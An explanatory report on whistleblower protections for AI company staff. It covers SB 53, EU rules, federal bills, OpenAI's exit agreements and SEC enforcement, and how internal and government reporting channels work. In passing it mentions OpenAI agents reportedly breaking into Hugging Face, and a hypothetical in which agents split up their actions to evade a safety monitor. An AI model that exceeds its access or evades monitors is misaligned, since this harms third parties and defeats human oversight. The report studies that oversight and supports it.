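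Under New York's law, an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, and it does not need unusually strong evidence to do so. The EU directive favours employees more. Once someone shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the directive presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons.

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how hard these questions can be. The company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she flatly denies.

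The timing fits either account. To choose between them, a court would want to know when the discrimination complaint arose, whether the people who decided on the dismissal had clashed with her over the launch, and how the company had treated others accused of similar conduct. OpenAI would hold nearly all of this evidence, and some of it would be confidential to protect the person who complained. Both explanations could also be partly true, and the contributing-factor test exists for such cases. Managers might, for example, act more readily on a genuine complaint because the employee it concerned had been obstructing a launch.

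Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody could prove retaliation in this case. OpenAI would also have difficulty convincing outsiders that there was none. Other employees have to decide whether to speak up without knowing which account is right.

In court, strong rules on proof would help the executive only if the law protected her warnings, and it might not. SB 53's danger ground would not help her, because concerns about children using a product would not normally involve 50 casualties in one incident. Section 1102.5 would apply only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law.

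California law also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, unless the employer shows otherwise (LegiScan, *Protected employee conduct*, 2023). The rule names the chapter of the Labor Code that includes section 1102.5, but SB 53's section is in a later chapter. An employee who reports a catastrophic danger may therefore lack the presumption that protects a colleague who reports lawbreaking. A lawyer could try to rely on a more general phrase in the rule about employees' rights, but an amendment naming the later chapter would be safer.

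Gitau and colleagues want the same 90-day presumption in the federal bill. It would help most when an employee has little evidence except the dates. Someone who expects to lose their job could make a report to gain 90 days of leverage, but this is tolerable because the employer can still rebut the presumption with a documented history of poor work. An employer could also wait until day 91 to retaliate, which limits what the rule can achieve, although the ordinary two-step test would still apply after 90 days.

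### What the employee can recover

Under section 1102.5, the $10,000 penalty for retaliation goes to the employee, who can also recover lost pay and legal fees. The penalty is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large developer. LawAI calls it meagre and expects lawsuits to be a stronger deterrent.

Even this penalty may not apply to retaliation under SB 53's danger ground, because the statute ties it to violations of section 1102.5. *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, the California Department of Industrial Relations' list of the laws that the state's Labor Commissioner enforces, includes section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. LawAI, however, treats the penalty as applying.

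SB 53's most useful remedy is probably quick access to a temporary court order. A covered employee can request one against the employer as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider how the retaliation might frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The federal bill has no such provision, and Gitau and colleagues propose adding one.

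Under the bill, an employee who wins a retaliation claim would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if there was no final decision after 180 days. The bill borrows the procedures for the first complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. The time limits for a lawsuit are much longer, at six years from the retaliation or three from learning the relevant facts, and never more than ten. Unless Congress changes the 90-day deadline, an employee who waits four months to complain could lose the claim despite the longer limits for a lawsuit.

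Double back pay may also be worth less than it appears, because much of the pay at AI companies is in shares, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares an employee has not yet earned the right to keep. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for engineers at Anthropic, with median pay of about $557,000 a year and 44% to 57% of it in equity.

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who earns a salary of $280,000 and receives shares worth $1 million a year, and the case takes two years. The engineer loses $560,000 in salary and $2 million in shares, or $2.56 million in total. If back pay covers only salary, doubling it gives $1.12 million, which is 44% of the loss. If it also covers shares, doubling it gives $5.12 million. Gitau and colleagues would make clear that shares count by adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the bill's definition. This is one of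 their best proposals, since it costs an honest employer nothing and removes a doubt that matters most to senior staff, who tend to have the most shares.

Financial compensation does not protect an employee from having to leave the country. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas such as the H-1B, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A claim under the bill could not reach a court for 180 days. New York already treats a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation, and California has similar rules, but a company can end someone's right to stay just by withdrawing its sponsorship.

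Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing or failing to renew sponsorship because of a report should count as retaliation. An employee who made a credible case would receive permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. This help would have to come before the case was decided, since winning after deportation would be worth much less. Some people might file weak complaints to stay longer, so the proposal depends on how carefully officials judge credibility. Only Congress can make this change, because states do not control immigration status.

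The bill does not fine companies that retaliate. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines per violation of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation, or $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. They also propose prison terms of up to one year for people who knowingly and wilfully retaliate, and up to five years if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill is mainly about such dangers, the five-year maximum would apply to many typical cases. The fine seems more promising than the criminal penalties, which would require prosecutors to prove intent and could make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had raised a concern.

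### Where the federal proposals stand

In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. Congress was still weighing other additions to the bill in early December, according to the Washington Sun, and the whistleblower protections had not become law.

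The Great American AI Act, still a draft in August, has its own whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward but prefer Grassley's bill. The draft's three-year override of state AI laws could also weaken California's protections. Section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, so it might be overridden along with the rest of SB 53. Section 1102.5 applies to every employer and would probably remain in force, but employees could no longer use it to report breaches of SB 53's duties and would have to rely on whatever federal duties replaced them.

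## Contracts and secrecy rules that keep insiders silent

Protection against retaliation helps employees who speak up, but many never do because they have signed contracts that seem to forbid it. A confidentiality clause, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), bars them from sharing the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company, even over publicly known facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against whistleblowers, but LawAI points out that American law usually lets adults sign away their rights, and that an NDA can deter people even when a court might reject it.

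A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a former employee holds shares worth $2 million, which the company can cancel if the employee criticises it. The employee's lawyer thinks a court would side with the employee nine times in ten. If there is a 30% chance that the company acts, and fighting it costs $200,000, the expected cost of speaking is

0.30 × ($200,000 + 0.10 × $2,000,000) = $120,000.

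Most people would hesitate to pay that to warn strangers about a risk, and the company only had to write the clause.

Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Hearings are usually closed, so colleagues and regulators may never learn that an employee complained of retaliation. Employees who disclose company information also risk a lawsuit or even prosecution under trade-secret law, and an engineer can rarely be sure which facts a company will later call trade secrets.

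Limiting who can see information inside a company can keep insiders silent even without a contract. If only six people have seen a test result, a manager looking for the source of a leak has only six people to investigate. An employee who looks for confirmation in another team's files may also break the rules on access. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists improper system access and mishandling restricted data as misconduct. Such rules are hard to challenge because they serve a good security purpose.

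### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, according to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned) or being unable to sell it. Those who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company.

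The news site Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024. According to its report, quoted in Willison (2024), signers would breach the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. Recruits therefore could not easily learn from former staff what they would have to sign on leaving.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had refused to sign, risking vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. After the Vox report, the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Vox then reported on company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI may well never have cancelled any, since a company seldom has to carry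 out a threat that persuades nearly everyone to sign.

OpenAI backed down on 23 May. In a memo to former staff, which CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles carried, it promised not to cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo kept his. The company also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Quartz reported that it released former staff from existing clauses unless those clauses also bound OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

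### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who were still at OpenAI remained anonymous. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
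2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

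The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first, once an adequate one existed.

OpenAI whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the SEC, and on 1 July their representatives wrote to its chair asking for an investigation. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. In August, Grassley (2024) asked the company how many employees had requested such consent since 2023, and whether the company had granted it.

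### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI has met the first request on paper. Its 2026 policy reverses the consent rule that the whistleblowers alleged and lets staff report to an outside authority without telling the company first. OpenAI has also had an anonymous hotline since April 2024, but its own compliance team runs it, so it is not the independent route described in the second request.

The third and fourth requests have fared worse. OpenAI's policy counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. It does not protect staff who go to the public after other routes fail, except in an appendix on European law. Outside evaluators are also third parties, and some employees talk to them as part of their jobs.

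OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). One had been a contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. In the same commentary, another says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch runs AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is not neutral.

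The public evidence does not settle who is right. If the researchers broke a clear rule, OpenAI could reassure the remaining staff by publishing it. Until then, a cautious employee will probably tell evaluators less than the company would permit. The researchers warned of a chilling effect on colleagues, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

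In November 2026, Google DeepMind staff were still disputing a lifelong non-disparagement clause that many in London had signed as a condition of their jobs. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and one said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, but staff were evidently still worried. Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed its contracts for new staff, but researchers wanted the old contracts changed too (Radar Digital, 2026, *Google DeepMind*). Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, partly credits the engineer Sofia Liguori for the company's retreat.

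The SEC appears to have announced no action against OpenAI over the 2024 complaint, which is surprising because it had already fined other companies for similar terms.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent.

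| Company | Year | Fine | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor | 2015 | $130,000 | Witnesses in internal investigations needed the legal department's permission to discuss them |
| Monolith Resources, a private energy company | 2023 | $225,000 | Departing staff gave up their right to whistleblower awards |
| D. E. Shaw, an investment firm | 2023 | $10 million | Confidentiality terms had no exception for the SEC; departing staff had to state that they had filed no complaints to receive deferred pay |
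| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | $18 million | Clients who received certain payments could not contact the SEC voluntarily about them |

In the KBR case, the SEC knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped from reporting. The Monolith case shows that the rule applies to private companies, as OpenAI was in 2024. OpenAI's alleged terms combined a waiver of whistleblower awards like Monolith's with a consent requirement like KBR's, so the grounds for the complaint were fairly ordinary.

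The current SEC has made such cases a lower priority, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Debevoise. Debevoise still advises companies to check all their confidentiality agreements against the rule, partly because a later administration could revive enforcement. The SEC normally has five years to seek a fine, so a new administration taking office in January 2029 would have about four months to seek one over agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024.

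The rule also covers only reports to the SEC about securities law. An engineer who knows that a monitor missed 12 of 50 forbidden actions could rely on the rule if the company had misled investors about its safeguards. It would not help the engineer warn California's Attorney General about the danger itself.

### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. An employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of its confidentiality contracts cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee it sues.

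This immunity strongly protects an engineer who suspects that a developer has lied to the state, but it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. If the same engineer reports a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, SB 53 may protect their job, but the company could still threaten to sue over a secret in the report. A court might treat the lawsuit as retaliation, but the engineer cannot be sure of that in advance. Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger.

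The act also does not excuse unlawful access to files. An employee who breaks into a restricted folder to find proof may be immune for handing over the secret but still face a claim for how they got it. It is safer to tell an official where the proof is and let the official demand it.

### Contracts that SB 53 and the federal bill would override

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from adopting or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure the act protects. It also forbids them from making a contract that prevents such an employee from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Both bans cover only the employees whom the act protects for reporting dangers. They are poorly suited to exit agreements, which matter most after the person is no longer an employee.

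"Prevents" covers less than the SEC's "impede". A company could argue that a broad NDA that doesn't mention the government doesn't prevent reporting, because a court would never enforce it against a protected report, but the employee reading the NDA does not know that.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has a similar weakness. Employees could not waive their rights under it by contract, and an employer could not enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues object that this helps only people who know their rights and have already taken the risk of reporting. They propose a clause modelled on Rule 21F-17, which would make it unlawful to keep any agreement in place that staff could reasonably read as restricting protected reports. Companies would then have to correct old contracts as well as new ones.

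The proposal is sound, but it would also ban anything that "discourages" a report, which arguably includes a manager asking staff to try the internal hotline first. An exception for inviting, but not requiring, people to use internal channels would solve this.

The bill would also stop employers from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to keep whistleblower claims out of court. States could not easily do the same, because federal law favours arbitration. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law against making employees sign such agreements.

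### What companies have good reason to keep secret

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. When OpenAI described its changes after 2024, it kept its ban on revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, citing the technology's importance to national security. The ban is clearly justified for some information, such as model weights. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no later court order can retrieve every copy.

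The Right to Warn signatories accept secrecy for trade secrets, which their third request leaves protected. They disagree with companies about everything else a company calls confidential. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other non-public information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. OpenAI's security argument supports secrecy for trade secrets, but its misconduct rule covers both kinds of information.

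A better rule would depend on what harm a recipient could do with the information:

| Information | Who could receive it from an employee |
|---|---|
| Model weights and passwords | Nobody; officials can inspect them at the company |
| Instructions for evading a monitor, transcripts with weapons advice, unrepaired security flaws | Cleared officials with secure systems |
| Valuable training methods | Officials who must keep them confidential |
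| Numbers of failures, dates, skipped tests, reasons for a launch | Any responsible authority; the public if official routes fail |
| The terms of an NDA, and opinions based on public facts | Anyone |

Under this rule, the engineer could tell any responsible authority that the monitor missed 12 of 50 attempts. The engineer could tell only cleared officials exactly how the agent split up its actions, because an attacker could copy the method.

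A company could argue that the number alone is dangerous because it tells attackers that the monitor fails about a quarter of the time. That is a fair reason to delay publication briefly, but not to keep the number from the government or limit it to six people inside the company. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar period could apply here.

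## Internal channels and when staff may go outside

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats recounted this exchange, citing the New York Times, in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 29 October. They added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter.

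The two employees reached people with the power to act, which is more than many internal warnings achieve. But the public account mentions no investigation, written answer or report to the board. A good internal channel would guarantee all three, and an employee who doubts they will get them has a reason to go to an authority instead.

### What a working channel needs

Take the researcher whose test found that a monitor missed 12 of 50 forbidden actions. The draft risk report now says the monitor caught "most attempts", and the team lead has told the researcher to drop the matter. The researcher contacts the company's hotline.

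The researcher may want to stay anonymous, but the investigator will have questions. A good hotline therefore gives each person a private mailbox for exchanging messages without revealing a name. OpenAI says its Integrity Line works this way and that it cannot use metadata to identify anyone. Software protects the researcher's identity much less if only six people have seen the result. The investigator can reduce the risk of exposure by requesting every monitor test from the past quarter, which avoids singling out one team.

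The investigator should not work for the manager accused in the report, or for anyone whose bonus depends on the launch. Company lawyers are also a poor choice, because their duty is to the company. This is part of why the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

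Feedback helps the investigator as well as the researcher. If the investigator concludes that the 12 misses came from an old version of the monitor, the researcher may know that nobody has changed the monitor since.

The board should see reports without executives choosing which ones. The reporting system should keep each report's date and original wording, and nobody should be able to close a case without giving written reasons. Otherwise a manager can mark a warning "resolved in discussion", and after an accident nobody will be able to show what the company knew.

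### SB 53 as a specification

SB 53 turns some of this into law for large frontier developers. LawAI and Morrison Foerster (2025) describe its main requirements:

- Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.
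- The person who reported receives a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response.
- The board receives the reports and the responses every quarter.

LawAI considers the quarterly reports the most important feature, because they show the board what employees are worried about and let it oversee the channel. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

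The act does not specify who investigates, so the job could go to a close colleague of the accused manager. It also sets no standard for a useful update, so a company could arguably comply by writing "still under review" every month.

Quarterly reporting to directors can also be too slow. Suppose someone at OpenAI had used such a channel on 26 May 2026, when agents were getting onto the internet, and the company reported to directors at the end of each calendar quarter. The directors would have heard on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A report made on 1 July could have taken until 30 September to reach them. A company should therefore have a faster route for urgent reports, with a deadline of perhaps two days for telling a board committee.

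The act lets staff use the channel if they report in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause, so someone who makes an honest mistake can be left unprotected. Suppose the researcher reports 12 misses, but 9 of them came from a logging fault that a quick check would have revealed. If the manager guesses who made the report and retaliates, a court might find that the researcher lacked reasonable cause.

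The legislature could fix this by protecting every good-faith report made through the internal channel and keeping the stricter test for reports to outsiders. Checking a mistaken internal report takes the company a few hours, and the company could still discipline anyone who knowingly made a false one. The present rule gives a cautious employee a reason to gather more proof before reporting, which takes time and may mean opening files they have no permission to read.

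### What the companies have published

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel, but not to publish the policy for it. In January 2026 LawAI could publicly identify only OpenAI as a large developer, though other companies have probably passed the thresholds since. The table shows what AIWI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found between November 2025 and January 2026.

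| Company | What it has published | Who handles a safety concern | Reports to outside authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A general policy, revised in January 2026 | Compliance team, with subject experts | Allowed without telling the company |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy only | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Protected, according to its survey answers |
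| Google DeepMind | No policy of its own; Google has a public code of conduct | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | Nothing, but it says that it has an internal policy | Not public | Not public |
| Meta and Mistral | Nothing, or only fragments | Not public | Not public |
| Z.ai | Declined to answer | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed, but it treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct should receive an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right decision-makers have enough information. It may refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI states that this review is not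 a formal investigation, and promises the employee only a notice when it ends.

Some safety disputes are disagreements between reasonable people, and an investigator looking for a culprit would not help. But the review might have done little for the two employees who warned about monitoring. Executives with authority over testing had heard the concern and made a decision, so Compliance could have closed the case without asking whether the decision was good.

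An employee may be able to get the fuller procedure by describing the problem differently. The policy treats failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern and breaking an AI safety law as misconduct. Since SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its own published framework, many such failures should count as both.

OpenAI's policy also defines good faith as a "reasonable belief", so it has the same gap as SB 53. The policy does not protect knowingly false reports, but it leaves unclear whether it protects someone who is honest but careless.

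AIWI judged that the January revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations on the previous version. AIWI and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* both criticized having OpenAI's legal team run the channel. Compliance now coordinates it, though OpenAI (2026) still lists Legal among the teams that handle reports of legal or policy violations. AIWI found no commitment to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports, and no way to appeal, though OpenAI may do these things without writing them down. AIWI also noted that the policy opens the anonymous line to all staff, which is more than SB 53 requires.

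Anthropic's policy covers much less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that misconduct outside its scope falls under policies that Anthropic has not released. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a hotline company, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A researcher who thinks a risk report is misleading would therefore be complaining to one of the people who approved it, unless the complaint names the officer, in which case it goes to the president. Sending all such complaints to a director would be better. However, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how its channel works.

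The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind referred the institute to Google's code of conduct and to internal policies. The code forbids retaliation, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but a researcher can learn little from a general code about who would read a report on a dangerous model. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

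Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for publication, but AIWI's founder would not name the company. Secrecy is hard to justify, because a description of who reads complaints and how quickly contains no technology a competitor could copy.

### Inside first, or straight to an authority

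Companies have long argued that employees should have to report internally before going to the government. They made the argument most forcefully over the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires the SEC to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted the SEC to pay only people who had first reported through their company's internal channel. Companies had spent heavily on hotlines since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and feared that large rewards would draw staff away from them. They argued that a company that learned of a fraud from the SEC would learn too late to prevent some of the losses, and that an employee might let a fraud grow because a bigger penalty meant a bigger reward. The groups also expected the SEC to receive more weak tips than it could handle.

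In 2011 the SEC refused to make internal reporting compulsory, but it did reward people for doing it. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report, so a colleague cannot gain priority for an award by reaching the SEC in the meantime. Using the internal channel can also increase the award. These incentives answer most of the companies' case for compulsory internal reporting without forcing anyone to warn a manager who might destroy the evidence.

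In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court agreed with an employer that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley still protects many internal reports, but with less generous remedies. The employer's win therefore gives well-advised employees good reason to write to the SEC before, or at the same time as, they tell the company.

Most employees seem to raise concerns inside the company first. AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, in which three-quarters of the people who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. Award winners are an unusual group, and the SEC's rules encourage them to report internally, so the share among all whistleblowers could be higher or lower. A journalist writing in Transformer says almost all of the whistleblowers he had worked with had tried an official channel before approaching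 the press or legislators, though he would not have met those whose employers fixed the problem.

Reporting internally can be dangerous. AIWI gives a figure of 95% for the share of retaliation cases documented by the SEC in which the person had reported internally first. That sounds damning, but it means little without knowing how many whistleblowers start inside. If 75% do, their risk of retaliation relative to everyone else's is

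(0.95 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3.

If 90% report internally first, the ratio falls to about 2, and if 95% do, there is no difference. Some difference is likely, because an employer cannot easily punish someone for a report it does not know about.

These figures support letting staff choose whether to report internally first. If about three-quarters of people go to the company first voluntarily, requiring it would mainly affect the remaining quarter, who probably include those with the most reason to distrust their managers. Some of them would comply, and others would say nothing. California, unlike New York, already leaves the choice to employees, and the main federal proposals would too, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

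The companies' argument is stronger in AI than in finance in one respect, because few officials can judge whether a monitor's 12 misses in 50 runs are alarming, and its designers may be able to fix it in an afternoon. Employees therefore have good reason to tell the company as well as the authority, unless they fear retaliation or the loss of evidence.

### When other routes fail

The EU's Whistleblower Directive encourages internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the employee does not fear retaliation, but it lets people go straight to an authority. A company has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and then up to three months to give feedback. An authority can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

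The directive protects people who go public as a last step, once they have reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the company, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public at once because they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent or manifest danger, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy evidence.

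A researcher at OpenAI's Dublin office who reported a breach of the AI Act and heard nothing for months could go to a newspaper with some legal protection, while a colleague in the same role in San Francisco could lose their job for doing so.

The waiting periods suit a slow fraud better than a fast-moving technical failure. Only 46 days passed between 26 May and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. An employee who reported on 26 May would still have been waiting for feedback when the break-in began, and would have needed the exception for imminent danger. Few people would have recognised the danger as imminent in May. Shorter deadlines for feedback on safety reports, such as two weeks, would help more than wider permission to speak to the press.

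Outside safety groups fit neither category, since they are not authorities and a private conversation with them is not public disclosure. The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 is partly about contact with such a group. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that OpenAI was still developing its rules while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. OpenAI maintains that they broke clear policies.

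Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. An employer can fairly object to disappearing work messages, since they leave no record of what left the company. An employee may use them for an innocent reason, or because they fear the employer. OpenAI's policy counts the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct but has no procedure for discussing a safety problem with an outside group, which the researchers had asked for. Such a procedure could name the permitted organisations and topics, and provide an approved messaging system whose records go to a board committee if a dispute arises.

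### Why more reports can be a good sign

AIWI notes that companies with more internal reports tend to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits later, although executives often treat a high number of reports as a sign of trouble. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, found this pattern in nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, after allowing for differences such as size. The records came from NAVEX, whose software Anthropic uses.

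Stubben and Welch described an earlier version of the study, covering 1.2 million reports, in a 2018 article. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the difference between an average company and one with a fairly busy hotline, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

For example, suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 20% of them, while another has 50 problems and its staff report 60%. The second company receives more reports than the first (30 against 20), even though it has fewer unreported problems (20 against 80).

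The study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both earn their employees' trust and break fewer laws. If so, a new hotline at a badly run company would change little. Most hotline reports concern ordinary matters such as harassment or theft, which are common enough for useful statistics. But a frontier developer might receive five serious safety reports in a year, and a rise to eight could be chance.

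Directors therefore need to know more than the number of reports. They could ask how many were anonymous, how many proved correct, how long each stayed open, and how many of the people who made them were still at the company a year later. AIWI wants developers to publish such figures, but none does so regularly. Anthropic has informally shared some information with METR about the use of its channel.

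Many of the current and former staff AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's internal channel, and one said that managers automatically learned which employees had attended training on it. If the directors of such a company see no safety reports for a quarter, they should find out how many employees know the channel exists and would dare to use it.

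## Running the government office that receives reports

A government office that receives employees' reports needs staff who can understand and act on them. The EU AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, describes it as the first in the world to specialise in AI (*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025). In California, the Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports through an online portal, and the Attorney General runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers in all industries.

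In each case, someone has to receive the report, protect the sender, acknowledge the report, sort it by seriousness and urgency (triage), check the facts, refer it or act on it, and tell the sender what happened.

| | EU AI Office tool | California emergency office's portal | California Attorney General's hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | People with a professional link to an AI provider | Developers and the public | People who know of suspected lawbreaking |
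| Identity | Sender can stay anonymous | Confidential | Confidential during the initial review |
| Acknowledgement | 7 working days | No deadline in SB 53 | No deadline in the Labor Code |
| Referral | Decides within 14 working days whether the case is its own | May share reports with other agencies | Must refer calls to the appropriate authority |
| Feedback | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | None required | None required |
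| Power to act | Can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and impose fines | No clear power to order changes | Can sue over breaches of law |

The EU deadlines are the ones eucrim lists. Neither the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page nor Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which hosts California's portal, gives the number of reports received. California's yearly incident totals should supply some of these numbers from January 2027, when the Attorney General must also start publishing figures on reports from employees.

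### Getting a report in without exposing the sender

The engineer who knows that a monitor missed 12 of 50 forbidden actions could report this through the EU tool in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving a name. Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI, and need the sender's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else.

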